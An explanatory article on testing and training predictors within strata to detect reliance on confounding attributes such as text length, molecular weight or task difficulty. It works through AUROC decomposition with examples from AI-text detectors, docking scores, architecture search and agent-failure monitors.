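# Training and testing within strata to check whether a predictor exploits a confounding attribute

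## What it means for a predictor to exploit a confounding attribute

A predictor is a trained model that gives each example a score or a class. The label is the property it is meant to predict, such as whether a machine wrote a text or whether a molecule binds to a protein. A predictor can match the label most of the time without detecting that property, by relying on another property that is correlated with it. If the machine-written texts in a collection tend to be longer than the human-written ones, a model that only measures length will seem to detect machine writing fairly well. To check for this, an analyst can divide the data into strata by the suspect property, then train and test the predictor within each stratum, where that property no longer varies.

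Suppose someone has 2,000 texts to sort into machine-written and human-written, 1,000 of them long and 1,000 short. Machines wrote 800 of the long texts and 200 of the short ones, and people wrote the rest. The label is the kind of author, and machine-written is the positive class. Length is an attribute, a property that every example has. A stratum is the set of all examples that share one value of the attribute, or one narrow range of values, so the long texts form one stratum and the short texts another. The base rate, or share of positives, is 50% in the whole collection, 80% among the long texts and 20% among the short ones.

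Accuracy is the share of examples that the predictor classifies correctly. It means little without the base rate: 80% of the long texts are machine-written, so calling all of them machine-written gives 80% accuracy. If the predictor outputs scores, computing accuracy also requires a cut-off between the classes, while computing AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value of 1 means that every machine-written text scores higher than every human-written one.

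The rule "long means machine, short means human" classifies 1,600 of the 2,000 texts correctly using length alone. A baseline that uses only the confounding attribute is an attribute-only predictor. A trained detector that also reaches 80% on these texts might have learned something about machine prose, or it might only be measuring length, and its overall accuracy would be the same in both cases.

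### Why size so often goes with the label

Length is one case of unit count, the number of parts an example has. A text has sentences, a molecule has atoms, and a neural network has hidden units (the internal nodes between its input and its output). Unit count is often suspected as a confounder, partly because it is easy to compute. If a model adds up a contribution from every part, its total tends to grow with the number of parts. Yang, Shen and Huang (2020), in *Predicting or Pretending*, had to work around this in a network that predicts binding energy as a sum over atoms. When they gave the network only the small molecule, without the protein, they used the difference between two such sums over the same molecule to keep the atom count from driving the prediction.

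The other reason is that whatever produces the positive examples often changes their size. Language models tend to give longer answers than people do, so a classifier can reach high accuracy from answer length alone, as Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) warn in *Detecting the Machine*. Before training their detectors, they matched each human answer with a machine answer whose word count was within 20% of it. The association can also run the other way. In the Kazakh data of *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), the machine outputs were shorter, and brevity became a cue for machine writing. A length rule learned on one of these datasets would favor the wrong class on the other.

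Molecular weight can be a confounder when predicting how strongly a compound binds to a protein. Once chemists have a compound that binds weakly, they often improve it by adding or changing chemical groups, so the stronger binders in a series tend to be heavier. In *Evaluating molecular docking for binding affinity predictions*, Tornesakis, Essex and colleagues (2026) tested how well weight alone predicts binding strength. Using 199 compounds and eight target proteins, they fitted a regression on molecular weight for each protein and compared it with docking programs, which compute how a molecule might sit in a protein and score the fit. Weight alone explained 23% of the variance in binding strength on average, compared with 22% for Smina, 19% for GNINA and 10% for AutoDock Vina. DOCK6 and MOE did clearly better, at 49% and about 40%. The regression had the advantage of a separate fit for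 each protein. Tornesakis and colleagues treat it as a null model that a docking program should outperform, and do not conclude that weight is a good guide to binding in general.

Some associations with size come from the way people assembled a dataset. In *Virtual Screening of Small Molecules Targeting BCL2*, which draws on public records for a single protein, the active compounds have a mean molecular weight of 782 and the inactive ones 428. Deliberate efforts to remove such an association can leave some of it behind. The builders of DUD-E, a benchmark of known binders and presumed non-binders, chose 50 non-binders for each binder to resemble it in weight and five other properties. *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance* cites a finding that every compound in the benchmark above 500 daltons (the unit of molecular mass) is still a binder. When Yang and colleagues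 removed the binders above that weight, the number of binders fell from 22,886 to 19,374, so a predictor could identify about 15% of the binders by weight alone.

A neural network's size may be part of what makes it accurate. In architecture search, engineers want to predict how accurate a network will be before using computing time to train it. More hidden units mean more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) notes that networks with more parameters tend to reach higher test accuracy, given suitable training. Quick predictors of accuracy often turn out to measure size. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) reviews the evidence that one well-known score, Synflow, is in effect a smooth parameter counter, and concludes that no single score of this type reliably beats the plain parameter count across different kinds of search.

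### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and confounders

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not.

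Machine learning researchers still use the name of the horse Clever Hans for a model that succeeds through an unintended cue. They also use the terms "shortcut learning" and "spurious correlations", and each term has its own line of research. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tries to bring these lines back together. Two surveys offer formal definitions, which differ slightly.

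Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, call a correlation between the label and an input feature spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Whether there is a shortcut therefore depends on the particular model as well as on the data and the task, and a model trained on data full of spurious correlations may not take any shortcuts.

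The running example is a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, which the model should classify by the bird rather than the background. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the correlation between background and species exists in the world. If one photographer had signed all the waterbird pictures and none of the others, the correlation between signature and species would come only from how the pictures were gathered. Text length can correlate with the label for either reason. Some language models may tend to write long outputs, but an experimenter who sets a minimum output length introduces the correlation.

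Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, define a spurious correlation as an association in the training data between the label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label, where the same attribute value can occur with more than one label. Such an attribute may still predict the training labels very well. By "non-predictive" they seem to mean that the association does not last, since they call these correlations spurious because they tend to change when the data change. Steinmann and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version of the survey, object that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious. For example, if the signature is on every waterbird photograph and on no other, it correlates perfectly with the label but has nothing to do with birds.

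Steinmann and colleagues seem right about the meaning of the word. But a stratified check can work only under the condition in Ye and colleagues' definition, that one attribute value occurs with several labels. If the attribute and the label are perfectly correlated, each stratum contains a single class, so there are no classes to tell apart within it.

In causal inference, a "confounder" is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate although neither affects the other. In the bird example, as Steinmann and colleagues describe it, the bird's characteristics cause both its habitat and its classification as a waterbird. Those characteristics are therefore the confounder, and the background is only correlated with the label. Many machine learning papers call the background the confounder, but Steinmann and colleagues would prefer them to call it a "shortcut" and keep "confounder"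 for its causal meaning. The phrase "confounding attribute" follows the looser usage and means a property that is associated with both the inputs and the label but is not what the predictor is meant to detect. The phrase doesn't imply a particular causal relationship, and a causal diagram is needed to determine whether the attribute is a cause of the label, a consequence of it or part of it.

### Four claims in one complaint

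Someone who complains that a detector is "just using length" is making several claims at once:

- Length is associated with the label.
- Length can be decoded from the inputs.
- The detector's scores depend on length, so that a change in length alone would change them.
- That dependence is a fault.

People often offer evidence for one of these as if it settled the rest. Each of them can hold while the next one fails.

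An attribute can correlate with the label without being available to the predictor. In most of the datasets behind *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026), the human documents had at least 200 words and the machine texts had at most 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so original length correlated closely with the label. The experimenters then cut both texts in each pair to the token length of the shorter one, so a detector that receives the trimmed texts cannot use their length to tell them apart. A trimmed text could still hint at its original length, because it may break off in the middle of a sentence.

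A predictor can ignore an attribute that is decodable from its input. For example, any program can count the words in a text, but a rule that scores texts by commas per hundred words doesn't use the total. Adding a second copy of the text doubles its length and leaves the score unchanged. Steinmann and colleagues point out that when relevant and spurious features occur together, a model could in principle rely on the relevant ones alone. In practice, models often rely on the spurious ones too, especially when those are easier to learn or less noisy. Still, being able to decode length from a text is no evidence that a given detector uses it.

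A correlation between scores and length also doesn't show that a detector depends on length, and assuming that it does is probably the most common mistake. In the invented collection, a perfect detector of machine writing would give the long texts higher scores on average, because machines wrote 80% of them. Abdelsayed and Boulaamane (2026), in *Molecular Dynamics-Guided Triage of Approved Drugs Against Escherichia coli Resistance Targets*, come closer to showing that docking scores depend on molecular size. They docked about 2,070 approved drugs to four bacterial proteins. For every protein, larger molecules got better scores, with rank correlations between 0.34 and 0.78 in strength, and the top ten lists had a median of 37 heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen), against 22 in the whole library. That alone might mean that large drugs bind better. But scores of this type depend mostly on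 the area of contact buried in the protein, and a large molecule has more surface to bury. Trimethoprim, an established inhibitor of one of the four proteins, also ranked 762nd of 2,068. The known mechanism and the misplaced drug are much stronger evidence of dependence here than the correlations are.

A predictor's dependence on an attribute can also be harmless or even right. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) describes how the scores of human texts spread out as the texts get shorter. Short texts contain less evidence about their authors, so the scores can spread this way even if the detector does not treat shortness as a sign of machine authorship. Applying one cut-off to texts of every length does harm, because it misclassifies more of the short human texts. *How Short Is Too Short?* proposes that the detector should report "not enough text" at lengths where it has too little power. Whether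 it is right to use an attribute also depends on the task. If the aim were to sort the bird photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature.

A harmless dependence can be hard to distinguish from a harmful one. The Kazakh detector in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human excerpts at its default cut-off. Training on texts with matched lengths lowered this to 13.2%, which suggests that the original detector had used a shortcut, treating brevity as a sign of a machine. At a stricter cut-off, calibrated on full-length texts, the same retraining lowered false alarms from 5.6% to 3.6%. Separate cut-offs for each length, with no retraining, lowered them to 1.5%. These figures don't show how much of the problem came from the shortcut and how much from noise, because a cut-off fitted to short human texts corrects both for scores that brevity has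 pushed upward and for scores that are merely more scattered.

### Holding length fixed

The simplest check tests the detector on the long texts alone, then on the short texts alone, to see whether it still scores machine-written texts higher than human-written ones. The rule "long means machine" gives every text in a stratum the same score, so its AUROC in each stratum is exactly 0.5. A detector that responds to the writing itself should stay above that. Accuracy is a poor measure here because about 80% of the long texts are machine-written and about 80% of the short texts are human-written, so the length rule is still right about 80% of the time in each stratum. A further check is to train a new predictor inside a single stratum, where length does not help predict the label.

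*A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) includes a check of this form. Its method uses statistics from exam scoring to describe each text by a few numbers, which differ between human and machine texts, with some overlap. When the texts were divided into short, medium and long groups, a similar separation appeared in every group and was strongest among the short texts. Length therefore does not account for the difference, at least when texts are divided into only three broad groups.

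In *Surprisingly Strong Performance Prediction with Neural Graph Features*, Kadlecová, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) studied quick scores that predict the accuracy of image-classification networks. They grouped the networks by their number of convolutions, the operations that slide a small filter across an image. Many of the scores correlated well with accuracy over the full set of networks, but not consistently within the groups. One score, jacov, had a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy among networks with one convolution and of 0 among networks with five. Another, l2_norm, was constant within every group, so it could only distinguish networks by their number of convolutions.

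## Base rates and the gap between pooled and within-stratum scores

The length rule classifies 80% of the texts correctly, both in the whole collection and in each stratum. Within a stratum, that 80% is just the majority rate, the share of the larger class. An analyst who compared only the accuracies would see no drop and might wrongly conclude that the detector does not depend on length.

Accuracy within a stratum should therefore be reported alongside the stratum's majority rate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the more unequal the classes are, the easier it is to reach high accuracy by assigning everyone to the larger one. Stratifying tends to make the classes more unequal. The whole collection was half machine-written, but splitting it by length produced two strata with classes at 80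 to 20. This imbalance grows as the attribute becomes more closely associated with the label, so accuracy is most misleading when the check is especially important.

Subtracting the majority rate shows that the length rule has zero gain, but it can also hide a real ability. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 70% of machine texts and 30% of human texts, whether long or short. A detector that looks only for this phrase correctly classifies 70% of the texts in each stratum. Its accuracy is ten points below the majority rate, even though it responds to the writing itself rather than just its length.

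Combining the two clues doesn't help accuracy either. Of the long texts without the marker, machines wrote 240 and people 140, so "machine" is still the better guess. Of the short texts with the marker, machines wrote 140 and people 240, so "human" is the better guess. A classifier with both clues is most accurate when it ignores the marker, and its gain over the majority rate is again zero.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of machine texts that the detector flags and the share of human texts that it clears. Inside a stratum, the length rule gets all of one class right and none of the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Its kappa, which measures how far accuracy exceeds the level expected by chance, is zero. Both measures show that the length rule does no better than guessing within a stratum. But the detector with two clues also has a balanced accuracy of 50% if it uses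 its most accurate cut-off. It would reach 70% with a separate cut-off for each length, so that it flags the texts with the marker in both strata. A balanced accuracy of 50% can therefore mean that the scores carry no information, or only that the cut-off is wrong for that stratum.

AUROC avoids the problem because it needs no cut-off. Within either stratum, the chance that a random machine text has the marker and a random human text lacks it is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The chance that both have it or both lack it is 0.42, and those ties count half. The detector with two clues therefore has a within-stratum AUROC of 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, and the length rule has 0.50. The stratum's base rate does not affect these values, since AUROC compares one positive with one negative.

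### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged texts that machines wrote, and recall is the share of machine texts that the detector flags. The AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends such plots for data with few positives, because readers can easily draw wrong conclusions about a classifier's reliability from an ROC plot.

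AUPRC is hard to compare across strata, though, because its chance level is the share of positives, as *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) notes. That level is 0.80 among the long texts and 0.20 among the short ones. The marker detector's average precision, a common approximation to AUPRC, is 0.87 on the long texts and 0.32 on the short ones, but its AUROC is 0.70 on both. Someone who looked only at average precision would think that the detector fails on short texts.

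McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show how AUPRC depends on the base rate by writing both metrics in terms of the false positive rate. This rate is the share of negatives that score above a cut-off, here the score of a random positive. AUROC is one minus the average of that rate. For AUPRC, the average is taken over the ratio of that rate to the share of all examples above the cut-off. AUPRC is one minus the product of this average and the share of negatives in the data.

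This affects which model a developer chooses, as well as how the model is described. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and improved a set of scores step by step, each time trying 15 small random reorderings and keeping the best. When they chose by AUPRC over both groups, the 5% group improved and the 1% group's AUROC fell. When they chose by AUROC, both groups improved together. On real datasets, selecting by AUPRC also favored the group with the higher base rate where base rates differed widely, but results were mixed elsewhere. A developer who selects a detector by its pooled AUPRC may therefore end up with one that favors long texts. AUROC is the safer choice for comparing strata, but a teacher deciding what to do about a flagged essay still needs precision, which for that purpose should depend on the base rate.

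### Pairs from one stratum and pairs from two

AUROC can also be misleading when an analyst computes it over the whole collection. This calculation compares each of the 1,000 machine texts with each of the 1,000 human texts, a million pairs in all. The length rule scores these pairs as follows.

| Machine text | Human text | Pairs | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Short | 640,000 | Right |
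| Long | Long | 160,000 | Tie |
| Short | Short | 160,000 | Tie |
| Short | Long | 40,000 | Wrong |

With half credit for the 320,000 ties, the rule scores 800,000 out of a million, so its pooled AUROC is 0.80. All 640,000 of its correct rankings come from pairs with one long text and one short text, and it ranks no pair correctly within a stratum.

The same bookkeeping works for any predictor. Let stratum *s* contain *P<sub>s</sub>* positives and *N<sub>s</sub>* negatives, and let *P* and *N* be the totals for the collection. There are *P* × *N* pairs altogether, and the share of them that lies within a single stratum is

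*w* = (sum over strata of *P<sub>s</sub>* × *N<sub>s</sub>*) / (*P* × *N*).

AUROC is an average over pairs, in which a correct ranking counts 1, a tie ½ and a wrong ranking 0. Averaging over all the pairs gives the same result as averaging over each of the two kinds separately and then weighting the two averages by their shares:

pooled AUROC = *w* × within-stratum AUROC + (1 − *w*) × cross-stratum AUROC.

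In the example, *w* is 0.32. The cross-stratum AUROC of the length rule is 640,000 / 680,000, or 0.941, and 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.941 is again 0.80. Any other predictor that uses only the attribute would also have a within-stratum AUROC of exactly 0.50.

A detector that uses both clues ranks long texts with the marker first, then long texts without it, then short texts with it, then short texts without it. Every long text still outranks every short one, so the cross-stratum AUROC remains 0.941. Within strata, the marker breaks some ties and raises AUROC to 0.70. The pooled AUROC is 0.32 × 0.70 + 0.68 × 0.941 = 0.864.

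| Detector | Accuracy, overall and in each stratum | Within-stratum AUROC | Cross-stratum AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.941 | 0.80 |
| Marker only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Length and marker | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.941 | 0.864 |

The detector that uses only the marker has the lowest accuracy and the lowest pooled AUROC of the three. Within strata, it performs as well as the detector that uses both clues, and the length rule performs no better than chance.

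How much the pooled figure can hide this depends on *w*. Ten strata of equal size with equal base rates give a *w* of 0.1, and 500 such strata give 0.002. An association between attribute and label lowers *w* further, which is why two equal strata give 0.32 here instead of 0.5. When *w* is close to zero, pooled AUROC measures almost only how well the predictor ranks examples from different strata against each other.

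The pooled score can also understate how well a detector ranks texts of the same length. Suppose someone applies the detector with two clues to a new collection in which machines wrote half of the long texts and half of the short ones. Its within-stratum AUROC is still 0.70, but ranking by length is now right for only half of the cross-stratum pairs, so the cross-stratum AUROC is 0.50. With *w* at 0.5, the pooled AUROC is 0.60. It is lower than the within-stratum AUROC because the detector's dependence on length only adds noise here.

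### Averaging over strata

The within-stratum AUROC in the decomposition is an average that weights each stratum by its number of pairs. An analyst could instead weight all strata equally. In the example, both methods give the same result because the two strata have 160,000 pairs each and the same AUROC. Suppose the collection also contained 100 very long texts, 90 by machines and 10 by people, and the detector reached an AUROC of 0.90 on them. Because this third stratum would have only 900 pairs, it would raise the pair-weighted average from 0.700 to just 0.701, while the equal-weighted average would rise to 0.767.

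The pair-weighted average is the fraction of same-stratum pairs that the predictor ranks correctly, and large, mixed strata dominate it. The equal-weighted average describes a typical stratum, but a handful of examples can change it substantially. Only the pair-weighted average fits the decomposition. Both averages exclude strata that contain a single class, because those strata have no pairs.

Epidemiologists have pooled strata in a similar way since 1959, when Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published a method for combining two-by-two tables. Their odds ratio and the pair-weighted AUROC both compare texts only within strata, and for a marker that is either present or absent, both start from the same products. Among the long texts, 560 machine texts have the marker and 140 human texts lack it, so the marker ranks 560 × 140 = 78,400 pairs correctly. It ranks 240 × 60 = 14,400 pairs wrongly.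 The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio divides each product by the size of its stratum, adds up the correct and the wrong ones separately over all strata, and takes the ratio of the two sums, which is 5.4 here. The pair-weighted AUROC adds up the same counts without dividing by stratum size, and gives half credit for ties. Doubling the size of a stratum therefore quadruples its weight in the AUROC but only doubles its weight in the odds ratio.

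Medical statisticians also stratify the whole ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate (the share of positives above the cut-off) against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, use a separate cut-off for each value of the covariate (an attribute such as a patient's age). They set the cut-offs so that the false positive rate is the same in every stratum, then plot the share of all positives that exceed their own stratum's cut-off.

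One can estimate the area under this curve by calculating, for each positive, the percentage of negatives in the same stratum that it outscores, then averaging these percentages. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, interpret the area as the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative with the same covariate value. They don't consider it clinically relevant, because doctors don't have to decide which of two people is sick, and they prefer to report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate.

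The covariate-adjusted area is also an average of the AUROCs in the strata, weighted by each stratum's share of the positives. In the running example, the positives are machine texts, and 80% of them are long. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.90 among long texts and 0.60 among short ones, the pair-weighted and equal-weighted averages would both be 0.75, and the covariate-adjusted area would be 0.84. Treating human texts as the positive class would change the adjusted area to 0.66. When strata differ this much, no single average describes them well. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) recommends a separate curve for each covariate value if accuracy changes with the covariate, and the adjusted curve if only the level of the scores changes.

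Janes and Pepe's real example is PSA, a protein in the blood that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. Men with the cancer tend to be older, and PSA rises with age, so some of PSA's apparent accuracy on the pooled curve comes from age. Janes and Pepe reanalyzed data on 429 men who developed the cancer and 1,287 men of similar age who did not. With the false positive rate set at 5% for every age, PSA detected 27% of the cancers. They warn against using the pooled curve instead, even though the two groups have similar ages. In matched data the pooled curve is too low, for the same reason that the pooled AUROC fell to 0.60 when machines wrote half the texts of each length.

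They also separate adjusted performance from incremental value, which is what a marker adds to the covariate. In the running example, adding the style marker to length raises the pooled AUROC by 0.064, from 0.80 to 0.864, while the marker's AUROC at a fixed length is 0.70. The 0.064 gain is relevant to someone willing to use length as evidence, and the 0.70 to someone who wants to know whether the detector can recognize machine writing.

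### Predicting when an AI agent will fail

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many turns, running commands or using tools and reading the results. Failed runs waste time and money, so developers want a monitor that reads an unfinished run and predicts whether it will fail. The reported AUROCs of recent monitors range from 0.85 to 0.94 and are typically computed on pooled runs of many tasks. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) suspected that these monitors were partly detecting hard tasks rather than runs that were going wrong.

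In their study, the confounding attribute is task difficulty, and a stratum is all of one model's runs on one task. They call the AUROC within these strata "within-task", and they treat failure as the positive class. Their first example uses two tasks from Django, a web framework, which the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second has a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Its AUROC within each task is 0.50, because it uses no information from the individual runs. There are 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run, and in 82 of them the two runs come from different tasks. The predictor ranks 81 of those 82 correctly.

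Full benchmarks have far more tasks, which makes *w* tiny. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used four public collections in which models attempt the same tasks repeatedly:

- 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with three Llama-3 models on 3,591 tasks;
- 67,074 runs from SWE-rebench, in which a single model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 6,306 coding tasks;
- 6,834 runs from LiveClawBench, with 17 models on 134 tasks in ten domains;
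- 10,000 runs from Latent Programming Horizons, in which two open models each made ten attempts at 500 coding tasks.

Between 22% and 41% of the strata contain both a success and a failure, and only those strata contribute same-stratum pairs. The same-stratum share of all success-failure pairs, *w*, is at most 0.00068 in the collections where it is reported. At that *w*, a monitor that improved from chance to perfect ranking within tasks would raise its pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003, if its ranking across tasks stayed the same.

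A "difficulty oracle", built as a reference, scores each run by how often that model fails that task. On the SWE-agent runs, its AUROC was 0.945 pooled, as high as that of the best published monitors, and 0.500 within tasks. The paper's own predictor, which reads the run so far, had a within-task AUROC of 0.517 after two turns, 0.543 after five and 0.653 after 20, while its pooled AUROC was 0.644, 0.686 and 0.746. Fewer than half of the runs lasted 20 turns, so the late improvement could be partly due to which runs were left. But within-task AUROC also rose in a fixed set of runs that all lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so some information about the individual run does slowly emerge.

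On the 67,074 SWE-rebench runs, no within-task signal emerged in the first 20 turns. Within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501, and every confidence interval included 0.5. Pooled AUROC stayed between 0.660 and 0.672, which on its own would have looked like a modest success.

These results don't seem to depend on the choice of predictor. EarlyEval, a released monitor, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had taken its first step. Its within-task AUROC at that point was 0.500, and it stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps. On the Latent Programming Horizons runs, classifiers that use a model's internal activations had an average within-task AUROC of about 0.51. For one of the two models in those runs, a baseline with three measures of how long the run had lasted had a higher pooled AUROC than the best of these classifiers at every checkpoint,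 but it was also at chance within tasks.

The agent's capability may matter more. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, failures tended to be less predictable in more capable models, with a rank correlation of −0.66. Within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat this only as an association, since the models differ in other ways. It fits the contrast between the Llama-3 runs, which showed some signal, and the runs of the more capable Qwen3-Coder, which showed none.

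Latent Programming Horizons then tested how good a monitor must be for early stopping to increase the number of solved tasks. It replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, with simulated monitors of known quality that could stop a run after five turns. The baseline policy already favored tasks with good odds of success for the tokens they required. For one of the paper's models, early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. Real monitors have an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55 after five turns.

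A predictor with a high pooled AUROC may well still be useful, because recognizing hard tasks helps in deciding which tasks to spend tokens on, though not in deciding when to interrupt a run. With a budget of 2 million tokens, a policy that estimated each task's odds from another model's results solved 162 of the 500 tasks, against 53 for a policy that took the tasks in turn. An oracle given the true success rates solved 173. Adding a real monitor to an allocation policy of this kind made no detectable difference. The replay favored allocation in one respect, because the policies were given each task's average token use in advance. Estimates from another model can also mislead. On SWE-rebench, a policy that started with no estimates solved more tasks than one that used another model's.

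### The same problem in reasoning traces

A month earlier, Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, applied the same decomposition to reasoning traces, the working that a language model writes out before its answer. Several studies had reported that a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, can predict whether the answer will be correct, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95, sometimes after only four tokens. Bulut points out that if a dataset contains one attempt per problem, *w* is zero. The pooled AUROC then includes no comparison between two attempts at the same problem, so difficulty alone could produce any value the studies report. The published study closest to Bulut's own test had only one attempt per problem.

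To test how well problem difficulty alone predicts correctness, Bulut took 192,315 public answers by the model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems and scored each answer by the success rate of the other answers to the same problem. For 92% of the problems, that meant only one other answer. This score uses neither the trace nor the question, and its AUROC was 0.873, in the middle of the range that the probe studies report.

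Leaving out the run being scored is necessary for a fair pooled score, but it reverses the ranking within a task. In the Django example, the prediction for the easy task's one failed run is based on nine successes, so its predicted risk of failure is 0. The prediction for each successful run is based on eight successes and one failure, so its predicted risk is 1 in 9. Every pair of a failed and a successful run within the task is then in the wrong order, and the within-task AUROC is 0 by construction. The pooled AUROC drops from 0.90 to 0.81. For this reason, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues left out the current run when they computed the oracle's pooled score, but used the plain average for its within-task score.

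Bulut also rebuilt an early probe on a dataset with 256 attempts at each of 128 math problems. After four tokens, its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Bulut tested the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers. Weighting each problem by its number of failures gave 0.496, and weighting by pairs gave 0.515. Both confidence intervals included chance. Later checkpoints, up to 512 tokens, were no different.

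In a follow-up, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations before training and did find a weak signal, with the probe reaching 0.556 after 32 tokens. Three of the 22 problems had a strong signal from the start. In two of those three, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. The signal within problems contributed almost nothing to the pooled score of 0.849.

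A model's certainty, measured from its next-token probabilities, follows a similar pattern. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four such measures in five models. In every model, every measure was better at identifying which questions the model tends to get right than at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. On the second task, the measures were near chance for GPT-OSS-20B. Asking the model directly doesn't seem to work either. In *ReasonOps* (2026), models that reread their own reasoning and predicted whether it was correct had a within-problem AUROC of 0.512.

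Zhou and colleagues used both kinds of information. They used certainty early in a response to decide how many responses to generate for a question, and certainty near the end to weight the votes among them. This gave 79.5% accuracy with less than a fifth of the tokens used by plain majority voting over 256 responses, which gave 78.7%.

### When the stratum leaves another attribute free

Stratifying by one attribute does not control for the others. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied seven models that each attempted the same 500 software issues once. Because no model attempted an issue twice, they could stratify by issue but not by issue and model together. A difficulty score based on the results of 16 other models had an AUROC of 0.924 pooled and 0.500 within issues. Two typical predictors were applied to each run after 20 steps. One used the last eight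 steps and the other used all 20. Their AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.63 pooled, and 0.60 and 0.61 within issues. Taken alone, the within-issue figures suggest that the predictors had learned something about how a run was going.

Some models, however, fail more often than others. Scoring each run by its model's overall failure rate, again without reading the run, gave a within-issue AUROC of 0.724, higher than either predictor's. The predictors never received the model's name, but a transcript can reveal it indirectly. Shi and Assunção therefore divided the within-issue pairs again, by whether the weaker or the stronger model had failed. The predictors ranked 68% to 69% of the pairs correctly when the weaker model had failed and the stronger one had succeeded, but only 42%, worse than chance, when the reverse was true. A predictor that relied on the run itself should have scored above 50% in both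 cases.

The reverse mistake is possible when the researcher wants to predict difficulty. Researchers often test difficulty estimates by combining them with each agent's ability and checking how well the combination predicts which tasks the agent will solve. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports that assigning every task the same difficulty still gives an AUROC of 0.715, since the agents differ in ability. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raises this to 0.806, even though these estimates don't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones within a benchmark.

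## Testing within strata and training within strata

The agent monitors that scored near chance within a task were trained on many tasks at once. Their scores don't show whether a predictor trained only on repeated runs of the same task would have scored above chance. To find out, an analyst has to vary the training data as well as the test data, which gives four designs.

| Design | Train on | Test on | Question it answers |
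|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled testing | All strata | All strata together | How well does this predictor separate the classes, by any means? |
| Within-stratum testing | All strata | Each stratum separately | Can this predictor separate the classes when the attribute is fixed? |
| Within-stratum training | One stratum | Other examples from that stratum | Do the inputs hold a learnable signal besides the attribute? |
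| Transfer testing | One stratum | A different stratum | Does the rule found in one stratum also work in another? |

Within-stratum testing evaluates an existing predictor, while within-stratum training creates a new one and so shows what can be learned from the data. Suppose a university has bought a detector of machine writing, and an analyst trains a new model only on long essays. If the new model does well, long essays contain evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote them, but the university's detector may not use that evidence. If the new model fails, the analyst learns only that this kind of model could not pick up such evidence from that many essays.

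### Yes-or-no answers can hide the signal

In the invented collection, machines wrote 80% of the long texts and 20% of the short ones. Suppose a model sees both length and the style marker and learns the correct probabilities. It gives a long text a 90% chance of being machine-written if the marker is present and 63% if it is absent. For a short text, the chances are 37% and 10%.

With a cut-off at 50%, its answers are therefore those of the length rule, and only its scores reveal the marker.

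A model trained on the long texts alone still answers "machine" every time, even though length no longer varies, because its probabilities of 90% with the marker and 63% without it are both above the cut-off. An analyst who looked only at the answers would conclude that long texts contain no signal besides their length. If the analyst balances the classes, for example by counting each human text four times, the probabilities become 70% with the marker and 30% without it, and the answers follow the marker.

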